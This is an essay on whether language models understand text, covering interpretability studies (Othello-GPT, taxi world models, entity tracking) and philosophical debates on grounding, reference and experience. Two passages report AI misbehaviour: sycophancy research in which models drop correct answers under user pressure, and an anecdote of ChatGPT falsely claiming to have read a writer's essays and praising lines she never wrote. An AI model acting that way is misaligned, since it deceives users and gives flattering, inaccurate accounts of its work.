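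Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, answered almost perfectly at every level. The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of older models, by comparing the probabilities of right and wrong continuations. Accuracy rose from 53.5% for the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 89.6% for the largest (12 billion), and reached the human level at 410 million. Performance stayed similar when the objects had invented names or did not belong in the scene, so the models were not just relying on where such objects usually are.

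These results do not show that models understand stories better than people do. Participants had 40 seconds to read and apparently had to answer from memory, while a model can attend to the whole story when it receives the question. The objects in the stories also changed only in location. The researchers left out changes such as burning and did not ask about anyone's mistaken beliefs. A model could succeed by finding the last place the text connects with the object, which would be enough to say where Mara left her letter but not to explain why she opened the drawer.

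*PragWorld* (2025) tests something similar with 364 yes-or-no questions about what has been established in conversations cut off at successive points. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did well without extra training, and smaller ones improved a great deal with it. Both tests use short texts, so neither shows whether a model could keep track of a letter through a novel.

A correct answer also doesn't show when the model worked it out. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They gave a model descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". The text ended with "Box 1 contains the", and the model had to complete the sentence. If the model had kept track of all the boxes as it read, its activations at the last word should encode where every object was.

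In CodeLlama-13B, probes predicting which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time for objects the text had mentioned, against about 12% for guessing. Probes predicting only whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90%, against 50% for guessing. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information only once it becomes clear which box matters, and that it then gathers the changes in parallel rather than one after another.

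This shortcut causes errors. When an object is removed from a box, the model attaches a kind of tag to the object that makes the model less likely to name it at all, instead of recording that the object has left that particular box. The researchers used this finding to predict where the model would go wrong, and its answers matched their predictions. Cancelling the tag fixed some of the errors. A model that handled the Mara story this way might mark the letter as gone and then have trouble saying that Mara still expects to find it.

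The evidence that the model does not update a representation of the situation as it reads is less conclusive, because a probe can miss information if researchers look for it in the wrong form. This happened in an earlier series of experiments on a board game.

### Othello and the problem of unused information

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. Because a single move can change many squares, you can't read the position directly off the list of moves. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the researchers withheld one opening, which begins a quarter of all possible games, and the model still learned to produce legal moves in games that started with it.

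Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty worked badly. More complex probes recovered the board with error rates as low as 1.7%, but a critic could suspect that such a probe computes much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes succeeded almost perfectly when they classified squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model had encoded the board in a simple form, from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. The probes for all seven boxes might have missed something for a similar reason.

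The opposite objection to probes is that a model may not use the information they can extract from it, as *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) points out. On a functional account, information that does not affect what the model does cannot be part of its understanding.

Researchers reply to this objection by changing the model's activations. When Li and colleagues altered them so that a disc on the represented board changed colour, Othello-GPT chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by erasing a disc. These results are hard to explain unless the model was using its representation of the board to choose moves. However, Nanda and colleagues also found that the model seemed to rely on the representation less in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few empty squares remain.

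### A taxi model with an impossible map

The other main objection to inferring a world model from good performance is that the model can be accurate only within a narrow range. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary game in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows. Any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Checking one move at a time therefore reveals very little about whether a system tracks the position.

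Researchers trained models to predict the next turn of taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One model learned from the shortest routes between two points, one from the shortest routes under varying traffic conditions, and one from random wandering. All three almost always predicted a legal turn. To test them more thoroughly, the researchers used a test they call *compression*, which compares a model's predictions after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. The taxi's options from there are identical, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes. The researchers also forced the models to take detours.

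The table combines some of their results with a later measurement by Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, whose study comes next.

| Training routes | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid journeys when 75% of turns were forced detours | Intersections that the later study could read from the activations with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 0.05 | 0% | 17.1% |
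| Random | 0.50 | 51% | 99.6% |

The forced detours in the third column were the legal turns to which the model assigned the lowest probability. When Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the routes that the third model produced, it contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether a few errors could cause this, they added random errors to correct routes at the rate the model made them. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map.

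Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the model trained on random routes and came to a different conclusion. They averaged its activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average to get a vector for each one. They then let the taxi drive to one intersection, subtracted its vector and added that of another. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model chose the turn that led from the second intersection to the destination. It never did so without the change, and did so in only 8% of cases when they added the vector of a random intersection.

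The strength of this change was one and a half times the measured difference between the two places. At the natural strength, the model still chose the right turn in 76.5% of cases. This makes the result more informative about ordinary processing than experiments that force a feature far beyond its usual range.

The same study shows why the objection about unused information is serious. A trained probe could identify the current intersection with up to 98.1% accuracy, but when the researchers used the probe's vectors to move the taxi, they succeeded in at most 59% of cases. A vector that is good for reading information is therefore not always the one the model uses. The researchers could also predict the latitude and longitude of intersections very accurately from the activations, but they do not claim that the model uses this information.

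If the map is good, the impossible streets must have another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues attribute them mainly to how the model tracks the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping vectors (*superposition*), so the vector for one place slightly activates those for others. This usually does little harm, because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar vectors, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one. But when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go, the signal for the correct place becomes weak, and the vector for a wrong intersection can dominate and lead to an illegal turn. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in training and 5.4% of those in the test that produced the map. Because these errors follow a pattern, it is not surprising that random errors produced a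 different map.

The researchers confirmed part of this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct place after every move. The share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, so the model could use its map better than it normally did. But the score was still well below 1, so this correction did not remove the problem.

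The later study partly changes how we should read Vafa and colleagues' results. For the model trained on random routes, a low compression score did not mean that a map was missing. For the other two, the later study gives Vafa and colleagues some support, since only a small share of the intersections could be read from the models with at least 90% accuracy. That support is limited, because Vafa and colleagues' own probe identified the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. These two models also contained usable information about the direction of the destination, which may help explain how they found short routes so well.

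Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed all three seats, but its compression score was 0.21 because it often treated two sets of clues differently even though they left the same seating arrangements open. GPT-4 is an old model, and given the taxi study, we cannot tell from such a score alone whether it lacked a representation of the seats or failed to use one reliably.

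Interventions therefore answer the objection about unused information better than the one about narrow range. They can show that a model uses a representation, and sometimes why it fails, but explaining why a model loses its place on long journeys doesn't make it reliable on them. Similarly, a model reading a story might represent both the burned letter and Mara's belief about it, yet use the wrong one after fifty pages about other matters. It would be reasonable to say that such a model understands short stories about letters, and to wait for tests before saying the same of longer ones.

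### Three tiers and many mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz arrange their three varieties of understanding as tiers and cite evidence for each. The lowest tier is conceptual understanding. Their evidence for it includes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and seems to represent transport infrastructure in general. In another study, a feature for eyes responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face, and to code that draws eyes. A similar feature for Mara's letter would respond whether the text called it a letter, a note or the envelope she had left behind.

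The next tier is state-of-the-world understanding, or the grasp of facts. Models learn some facts in training, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and experiments suggest that the feed-forward layers are mainly responsible for recalling them. Other facts change while the model processes a text, and the main evidence that models can track these is Othello-GPT. The highest tier is principled understanding. The clearest case is the small network that stopped relying on memorised sums, but Beckmann and Queloz also cite a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that compares a line's length with the permitted length to determine when to start a new line. To explain the Mara story, a model would need principles such as that fire destroys paper and that people act on what they believe.

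The tiers coexist even as a model improves. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms of very different quality, which work in parallel and largely without central control. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part estimates that the answer is around 92 while others work out its last digit, and together they produce 95. Othello-GPT combines its representation of the board with narrow rules about particular squares, and with neurons that track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common at that stage.

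Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by removing the parts of a model that matter only for a few specific inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason and to answer questions about a text it was given. This suggests that reading a supplied text relies more on general mechanisms than reciting a familiar one does.

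Beckmann and Queloz think that the mixture of mechanisms in a language model makes it harder to attribute understanding to the model. Models contain a mechanism that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it. A model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid one about apples being fruit. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people rely on shortcuts too, but people can notice and override them, and they look for a few principles that explain many facts. They conclude that a language model's understanding cannot justify the same trust as a person's, because we cannot tell from good results which mechanisms produced them.

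A system may have a single understanding of something even if it uses many mechanisms. The taxi model uses separate mechanisms to represent intersections, keep track of its position and head for the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues disabled the last of these, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. The mechanisms do different jobs that all help the model complete the same journey. In the argument about apples, by contrast, two mechanisms produce competing answers to the same question, and the system can end up giving the worse answer.

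For a text, we could tell these cases apart by changing one fact and checking whether everything that depends on it changes too. If a neighbour phones Mara about the fire before she comes home, a model should change its answers about what she believes, why she opens the drawer and what she is likely to say to Tom. If all the answers change consistently, it matters little on a functional account how many mechanisms produced them. If one answer is that Mara knows about the fire and another is that she opens the drawer to get the letter, the model has pieces of an understanding that contradict each other.

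## Whether words must be connected to the world

If the cracks in a wall happened to match the streets of Manhattan, they would not be a map of Manhattan, because nothing connects them to the city. Some philosophers and linguists think language models have the same problem. On this view, a model might represent the letter, the drawer, the stove and Mara's belief in the right relations to each other, and its answers might depend on these representations, but the representations would not be about letters or stoves. The model would lack *grounding*, a connection between words or internal states and the things they are about.

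### The Chinese room

John Searle devised the Chinese room in 1980 to oppose the claim that the story-reading programs of Roger Schank and his colleagues could literally understand stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People infer that he didn't eat it. On the view Searle opposed, a program that gave the same answer would understand the story.

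Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and English rules for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, copies out the characters they lead to, and passes them back. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea that they concern a hamburger. He later stated the argument in three premises:

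1. A computer program is purely formal, which means that it specifies what to do with symbols by their shape and not by their meaning.
2. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to produce contents.

Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for having a mind. Most of the dispute is about the third premise. The room is supposed to support it, because the man does everything the program specifies but learns nothing about hamburgers.

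According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and paper, and the whole system is what understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Searle assumed here that if the man doesn't understand the story, nothing in him does. Critics object that the memorised rules might form a second system in the same head. The man could then correctly answer a question about the hamburger in Chinese but not in English. Searle found this absurd, but the thought experiment shows only what the man would notice, so it cannot rule out a second system.

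According to the robot reply, the room doesn't understand because it is isolated from the world. A computer inside a robot that could see hamburgers and pick them up might understand the word "hamburger". Searle replied that anyone who argues this has conceded his main point, that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He also denied that putting the computer in a robot would help. If some of the characters came from a camera and some of the man's answers moved the robot's arms, the man would have more characters to process but still wouldn't know what any of them meant.

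Durt reaches a similar conclusion about language models. He thinks that models handle only co-text, the text around a word, and that sensors and motors would merely add more of it, as data that relate to other data. But a similar description fits the brain, which receives electrical pulses from the eye and not the objects themselves. If additional signals can never supply content, it is hard to see how a brain acquires any. Searle's answer was that brains have causal powers that a program lacks, and he compared a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. Durt argues instead that other people's behaviour means something to a baby before she knows any words, and that a child can learn "cat" from a single example because the animal is already part of her world. This is plausible about children, but it doesn't provide a test for whether a machine with a camera has begun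 to live in a world in this sense.

### A dictionary with no way out

Stevan Harnad named the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) recounts his analogy of a Chinese dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who looks up "letter" might find the symbols for "message" and "paper", then look up "message" and find more symbols, without ever reaching an actual letter. Harnad allowed that a person who already speaks another language might crack the dictionary like a code, but someone learning a first language from it would have nothing to start from.

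Harnad left open the possibility that machines could understand. He proposed that some words get their meaning from the ability to recognise things by perception, and that other words can inherit meaning from these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a striped horse, can recognise the first zebra they see. On this proposal, a reader of the Mara story doesn't need to have seen a stove, as long as they can recognise things such as fire and metal and know how a stove combines them. A model trained only on text lacks this starting point because it cannot recognise anything by perception.

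The dictionary is an imperfect analogy for a training corpus because it contains only definitions, whereas a corpus also describes people hiding, posting and burning letters. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the right patterns of words occurring together may be enough to ground a model's output, provided that they were "caused in the right way". It presents this as a possibility worth taking seriously, not as a finished solution. The condition still depends on a connection to the world, since the patterns exist only because people dealt with actual letters and wrote about them.

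### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known version of the argument about language models in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at detecting patterns and eventually can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place.

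Small talk goes well because the octopus has seen a lot of it. Then the other islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it worked. Later she reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it doesn't know what the words "coconut", "bear" and "stick" refer to. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) describes the failure as being unable to find the coconut among other objects.

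Finding a coconut requires perception, so any system that handles only text will fail at it. Giving useful advice about a bear requires only text, so the octopus thought experiment yields a prediction that can be tested on language models. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless replies. Language models of 2026 routinely answer such questions sensibly, so this failure is not a general limit on systems that learn from text. The comparison is not entirely fair to Bender and Koller, since a model's training text contains far more about bears than two islanders would ever write, and developers now train many models on more than text.

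The deeper claim is that even a reply that saved the islander's life would have no meaning for the octopus. This depends on how Bender and Koller define meaning. They treat it as a relation M between expressions and *communicative intents*, which are what speakers use expressions to achieve:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, so M contains pairs such as the words "open the window" and the intent that someone open the window. An intent is about something outside language, and to understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. The argument is that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone, because the training text contains expressions but no intents, and a learner cannot work out how two things are related if it has access to only one of them.

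The argument depends mostly on its definition of meaning. If meaning were a relation among expressions, or among the concepts behind them, text would contain much more evidence of it. The second step is also open to doubt, because people often use effects to learn about causes they cannot observe. Piantadosi and Hill point out that scientists can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity causes that movement. Human concepts and intentions similarly cause people to write what they do. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a 1980 physics result showing that researchers can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a multidimensional system from measurements of just one dimension. These comparisons show that a learner might recover something about intents from text, but experiments on trained models are needed to find out how much.

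### Meaning as the role a concept plays

Piantadosi and Hill also reject the definition. They argue that Bender and Koller assume, without demonstrating it, that reference is the key to meaning. People can reason about justice, though there is no object they could point to, and about perpetual motion machines, which cannot exist. Even for ordinary objects, the things a word refers to don't seem to determine what it means. We can imagine postage stamps that are made of clear glass, are larger than a house, or exist only online. Nobody considered all of these when learning the word, but we would recognise each as a stamp because someone pays for it and uses it to have a letter delivered.

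According to *conceptual role* theory, the meaning of a word is largely its place in a network of other concepts. Ned Block illustrates this with the equation f = m × a, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately. Most people can't explain what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about the equation still have meaning. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers have to examine how a model's states relate to each other to determine whether those states have meaning, because the model's architecture and training data can't settle the question.

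They cite two studies that did this. One found that a model trained on text represented colour words in roughly the same relations to one another as the colours themselves. The other found that models could match such a structure to the real one after a few examples. If these results generalise, the octopus would need to see only a few objects before it could work out which of the others was the coconut. It would still need to see some objects, but far fewer than if it had to learn each word separately.

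The theory has well-known difficulties. Millière and Buckner mention that if a word's meaning depends on the whole network, changing one part could change every meaning in it. They also note that Block's original version included links to sensory inputs and behavioural outputs, which a text-only model doesn't have in any straightforward sense. Roles alone also may not determine what a word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from "water" even though the word referred to different liquids, so something other than the inferences must account for the difference.

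### Reference through a community

According to Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, a word is connected to what it refers to by the history of its use. "Water" refers to different liquids on Earth and on Putnam's imaginary Twin Earth because people on the two planets have used the word for different liquids. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this view, called *externalism*, to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*

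One thought experiment begins with ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student called Luke texts the same sentence. It is false, because Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Yet all Luke has read about Peano is one sentence containing this mistake. He has never met Peano and could not tell him apart from Gödel. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because he learned it from people whose own use goes back to Peano.

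Experts can also help determine what a word refers to. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches still says something false when she points to an elm and calls it a beech, because her word refers to whatever tree specialists call a beech. Together, the two examples are meant to show that a speaker can refer to something without any experience of it and with hardly any correct beliefs about it.

This undermines the inference from "the model has had only text" to "its words refer to nothing". The text a model learns from records people using words for things, and the words keep that history even if the model has no access to it. Mandelkern and Linzen note that Bender and Koller make a different claim, that a model cannot *learn* the relation between words and the world. Luke's case shows that a word can refer to something even if the person using it has not learned, in any useful sense, what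 it refers to.

Whether a model's "Peano" refers to Peano depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open. The main reason for doubt is that Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did. They think only a very weak version of this requirement is plausible, because children refer successfully without thinking about linguistic communities, but they accept that a model may not meet even that version. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can replace the intention Kripke required, since the model exists to continue earlier patterns of usage, and Pepp (2025) argues that mechanical repetition is enough.

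Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, go further and deny that a speaker's intentions settle what words mean, even when the speaker is human. They start from three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if the system has intentions to communicate, and chatbots lack such intentions. Sceptics reject the first claim. Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject the third and treat ChatGPT as a full cognitive agent. Stone and Stojnić reject the second.

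Their evidence comes mostly from human mistakes. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the cat family, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has said something false, because "rats" still means rats. In another example, a doctor writes a text to his child about a test at four o'clock but sends it to a nurse by mistake, and the nurse tests a patient. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the message. In both cases, the public meaning of the words differs from what the person meant.

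Pronouns are harder, because "it" has no fixed reference and many philosophers think the speaker's intention supplies one. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of discourse supply it instead. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Stanley if the sentence compares two similar acts, and Phil if it describes a consequence. On their view the sentence is ambiguous between these two structures, but each structure fixes who "him" is, whatever the speaker was thinking. If a chatbot retold the Mara story and wrote that Tom "put it in the stove and lit it", the second "it" could then refer to the letter or the stove without the chatbot having either in mind. Their account of pronouns is controversial, and they call the opposing view the orthodoxy. The slips of the tongue are more persuasive, and they are enough to show that a sentence can have a meaning nobody intended on that occasion.

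This standard is easy to meet. Stone and Stojnić say that even a mindless program that stitched together passages from other people's writing would meet it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, because they work on text to which people have already given meaning. But both positions trace the meaning of the output to people, and neither treats that meaning as evidence that the model understands anything.

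### Functions selected by training

An account that relies on the history of words applies to a model's output, but it explains less about the activations that produce the output, which nobody has ever used to communicate. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how activations could be about anything. They distinguish five kinds of grounding, which Cojocariu (2026) lists in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*. A representation can be linked to senses and movement, to other words, to what speakers have agreed on, or to a body of knowledge. Only the fifth kind, *referential* grounding, connects it directly to things in the world, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is the kind in dispute.

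They say that an activation represents a thing only if it carries information about that thing through some causal connection, and training selected it for carrying that information. The second condition makes mistakes possible. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose nerve cells respond to flies and occasionally to bees. If the response represented whatever causes it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. But if evolution preserved the response because it helped frogs catch flies, its function is to detect flies, and a response to a bee is an error.

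Suppose a model has an activation that is strong when a text describes something that will burn. The first condition seems easy to meet, because people who had seen paper burn wrote some of the training text. The second is harder to meet, because learning to predict the next word rewards the model for matching texts, including fairy tales in which letters survive the flames. The activation's function may therefore concern only what people write about fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that later training can select for more than matching texts. When people rate a model's answers and prefer true ones, training strengthens the activations that help it get the facts right. If the activation were then strong for a letter engraved on steel, it would misrepresent the steel itself.

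This argument is weakest where raters prefer something other than the truth. Stone and Stojnić describe research on *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. The research found that many models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. If training selects partly for approval, the frog's problem returns, because the activation's function might be to track what burns or to track what raters think burns. Raters correctly think that paper burns in a lit stove, so their ratings on such questions could never show which function the activation has. Tasks with an independent check, such as whether a computer program runs, provide better evidence that training selects for tracking facts.

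Cojocariu accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident. They examine five conditions that philosophers have proposed for mental representation, including carrying information, affecting behaviour and having emerged from selection. They conclude that there is strong evidence that models meet all five, but consider it unsettled whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

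### What images, tools and feedback change

The objections above are easiest to state about models trained only on text, but many current models also process images and use tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines an agent as a system that acts, observes the effects and adapts its actions in response.

Images give a model information about stoves that doesn't depend on what anyone wrote. A model that can pick out the stove in a photograph of a kitchen can do something the octopus could not. With tools, a model can also act on the world and observe the results. If it controls a heating system and reads a thermometer, a mistake about whether the stove is lit leads to a reading that contradicts it. Feedback matters most when it changes the model's parameters, because that is the only way it selects some activations over others. A thermometer reading during a conversation can correct an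 answer, but it gives no activation a new function unless developers also use such results in training.

How much this matters depends on what someone thought was missing.

| Position | What images, tools and feedback would change |
|---|---|
| Searle | Nothing, because the system only has more symbols to process |
| Durt | Nothing fundamental, because sensor data are more co-text |
| Harnad | A great deal, if the system can recognise things and connect words to them |
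| Bender and Koller | Something, to the extent that the new data reveal what speakers intend |
| Piantadosi and Hill | They enrich meanings that the model already has in part |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Little, because the words already have a history of referring |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Feedback in training can select for tracking facts, even in a text-only model |

Better sensors will therefore not end the disagreement. They would satisfy someone who follows Harnad, but Searle and Durt have already said that no such evidence would count.

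### Meaningful output and a system that understands

Much of this debate mixes up whether a model's sentences have meaning with whether the model understands them, though either can be true without the other. Stone and Stojnić describe a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, but it assured her that it was reading every word and praised lines she had never written. Its sentences must have had their ordinary meaning, or they could not have been false, but it had understood nothing about the essays. Conversely, someone who understands the Mara story perfectly may say by a slip of the tongue that the *litter* burned.

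Coelho Mollo and Millière also separate grounding from understanding, claiming that some models have grounding but not claiming that these models understand language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that if grounding isn't evidence of understanding, it is unclear what grounding is good for. One answer is that grounding allows a system's states to be right or wrong about something, which is necessary for understanding a text. The states must also combine correctly and guide the system's answers.

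Suppose a model reads the Mara story and writes, "The letter burned in the stove." Stone and Stojnić would say that "letter" and "stove" have their ordinary meanings in that sentence, as they would if a simple program had copied it. Mandelkern and Linzen would agree if the model counts as part of the community of English speakers. Bender and Koller would say that readers supply the meaning. Their position is awkward because it implies that a reader who objected that the letter was still in the drawer would not be disagreeing with the output itself.

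Whether the model understands the words "letter" and "stove" is a separate question. The story is fiction, so Mara's letter never existed and no human reader has any connection with it either. If understanding the story requires contact with the world, it can only be contact with letters and stoves in general. The meaning of "letter" depends heavily on the role letters play. Someone writes a letter for someone else to read, and burning it can keep the message from its reader. A system that had never seen an envelope could learn most of this from text, and its answers about the story would depend on that knowledge. Piantadosi and Hill observe that a treaty remains valid after someone destroys the paper. Similarly, if Mara had kept a copy of her letter, a reader with a good grasp of the concept would know that the message survived when Tom burned the paper.

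"Stove" has more to do with perception, because people know stoves partly by their shape and heat. But a reader needs very little of this knowledge to follow the story. A child who has grown up with central heating can follow it after hearing that a stove is a metal box for burning things. Some would say she understands the word because she has seen other fires and other boxes. This view applies Harnad's requirement, which a text-only model fails. If understanding the word takes only what a reader needs to follow the story, then the definition and the ability to use it are enough. The model's lack of contact with stoves would matter much more if Mara pointed a camera at her kitchen and asked it where to look for the ashes.

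## Whether understanding must be experienced

A model that found the ashes with a camera would meet Harnad's requirement. Some philosophers would still ask whether the model experiences anything in understanding Mara's story, because they think comprehension includes an experience of grasping what the words mean. Philosophers call the felt side of mental life *phenomenal consciousness*, and their usual examples are pain and the sight of red. *Cognitive phenomenology* is the experience that goes with thinking, reasoning and understanding. Few philosophers deny that people experience something when they follow a story. They disagree about whether it is an experience of meaning, and about whether a system without that experience could understand.

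### Two people listening to the French news

The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined two people listening to the same news in French, one who speaks only French and one who speaks only English. Both hear the same sounds, but their experiences seem to differ by more than sound, because only the French speaker hears that, say, the trains are on strike. In *Cognitive phenomenology*, Strawson calls the experience of words as meaning something "propositional meaning-experience". He thinks people have it when they think and read as well as when they listen.

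Jorba (2012) sets out the general form of such arguments. They start from two situations in which a person's experience differs although its sensory and perceptual parts stay the same. If the only remaining difference is cognitive, understanding must add something of its own to the experience.

In the French case, the sensory parts probably differ. Speech in an unfamiliar language tends to sound like an unbroken stream, while a speaker of the language hears separate words. The French speaker may also be picturing an empty platform, worrying about how to get home, or paying more attention. A sceptic can say that these things account for the whole difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* describes someone who thinks that Paris is a beautiful city while hearing the words in inner speech and picturing the place. According to the sceptic, the inner speech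 and the picture are experiences, but the thought is not.

Looking at one reader whose interpretation changes avoids some of these problems. Suppose someone starts the Mara story believing that Mara makes shop signs and that the letter is a brass R. When Tom puts the letter in the stove, the reader realises that it is a piece of mail. The word hasn't changed, but it now seems different. The sceptic can still reply that the difference is a change of mental image, from a brass R to an envelope. To rule this out, a defender would need readers who notice the difference without any change in imagery or feeling, and it is hard to know how far to trust people's reports about such brief states.

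Some defenders therefore describe the contrast in more detail. People following a conversation seem to notice how each remark bears on the one before. Similarly, a reader of the Mara story seems to notice that it makes sense for her to open the drawer because she was out when Tom acted. It is hard to say what mental picture or mood could represent that connection. This is a better argument than the one from the French news, though the sceptic can answer that the reader judges the events to be connected without experiencing the connection.

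In *On What We Experience When We Hear People Speak*, Nes draws a different contrast, between a fluent listener and someone who has to translate. For the fluent listener, the meaning seems to come immediately with the words, much as we see an object as a cup without working out what it is. Nes defends *liberalism*, the view that grasping the meaning is part of what fluent comprehension is like, against objections from Casey O'Callaghan and Indrek Reiland. But someone who works through the bulletin with a dictionary also learns about the strike. If that reader lacks the immediate experience Nes describes, the experience may be a sign of fluency rather than a condition of understanding.

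Even if liberalism is correct, it doesn't follow that understanding requires experience. The contrast arguments concern people, who already have experiences, and show at most that understanding changes what those experiences are like. To conclude that a system without experience cannot understand, someone would also have to assume that understanding consists in the experience.

### Bourget's theory of grasping

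Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, defends the claim that understanding must be experienced. He distinguishes believing something from grasping it. In one of his examples, Jane has smoked for more than fifteen years and knows all about the dangers, but she quits only after a colleague who also smokes gets lung cancer. The diagnosis tells her nothing new about the risks of smoking, but she now grasps what she had only believed. Bourget proposes that grasping a proposition at a particular moment is having a conscious experience with that proposition as its content. People also grasp things while asleep or thinking about something else, which he explains as a disposition to have the right experiences when they need them.

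The main rival is the *inferential theory*, on which people grasp a proposition if their thought of it leads to the right conclusions and intentions. This is close to a functional account of understanding. Bourget makes four objections to it:

1. It is hard to state precisely. Suppose that how well someone grasps a proposition is the share of its consequences that they can infer. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences, and a brain can draw only finitely many, so the share is zero and nobody grasps anything. If we consider an ideal reasoner instead, everyone grasps everything they can think.
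2. Good inferences are not enough. Bourget knows that the Sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres and can infer that it would make a bad tennis ball. But if the figure stood for a volume ten times larger, nothing that went through his mind would be different.
3. Good inferences are not necessary. Someone looking at a rectangular page fully grasps its shape, even if they cannot work out that two identical triangles would make the same shape.
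4. The theory makes some explanations circular. Jane began to act on her belief because she grasped it. If grasping the belief just means being disposed to act on it, this explains nothing.

The first objection works only against a crude version of the theory, which requires readers to infer every consequence of a text. "The letter burned" implies that either the letter burned or Paris is in Spain, but a reader doesn't need to infer that to understand the sentence. The inferences that matter are those about steel plates, phone calls and what Mara believes. Nobody has an exact list of them, but a vague standard is better than one that everyone fails.

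The second objection is strongest for colours. Bourget quotes Knut Nordby, who could see no colours but knew a great deal about their physics and physiology. Nordby wrote that nothing in this knowledge could help him "to understand the true nature of colours". This is persuasive, but he lacked knowledge of what seeing colours is like, and seeing colours is itself an experience. It would not be surprising if people could understand an experience only by having it, but that wouldn't show that they need an experience to understand where a letter is. Jane's case is less persuasive, because fear or sadness might have made her quit. Bourget accepts that emotions can change people's behaviour without their grasping anything new, and stipulates that this isn't what happened to Jane.

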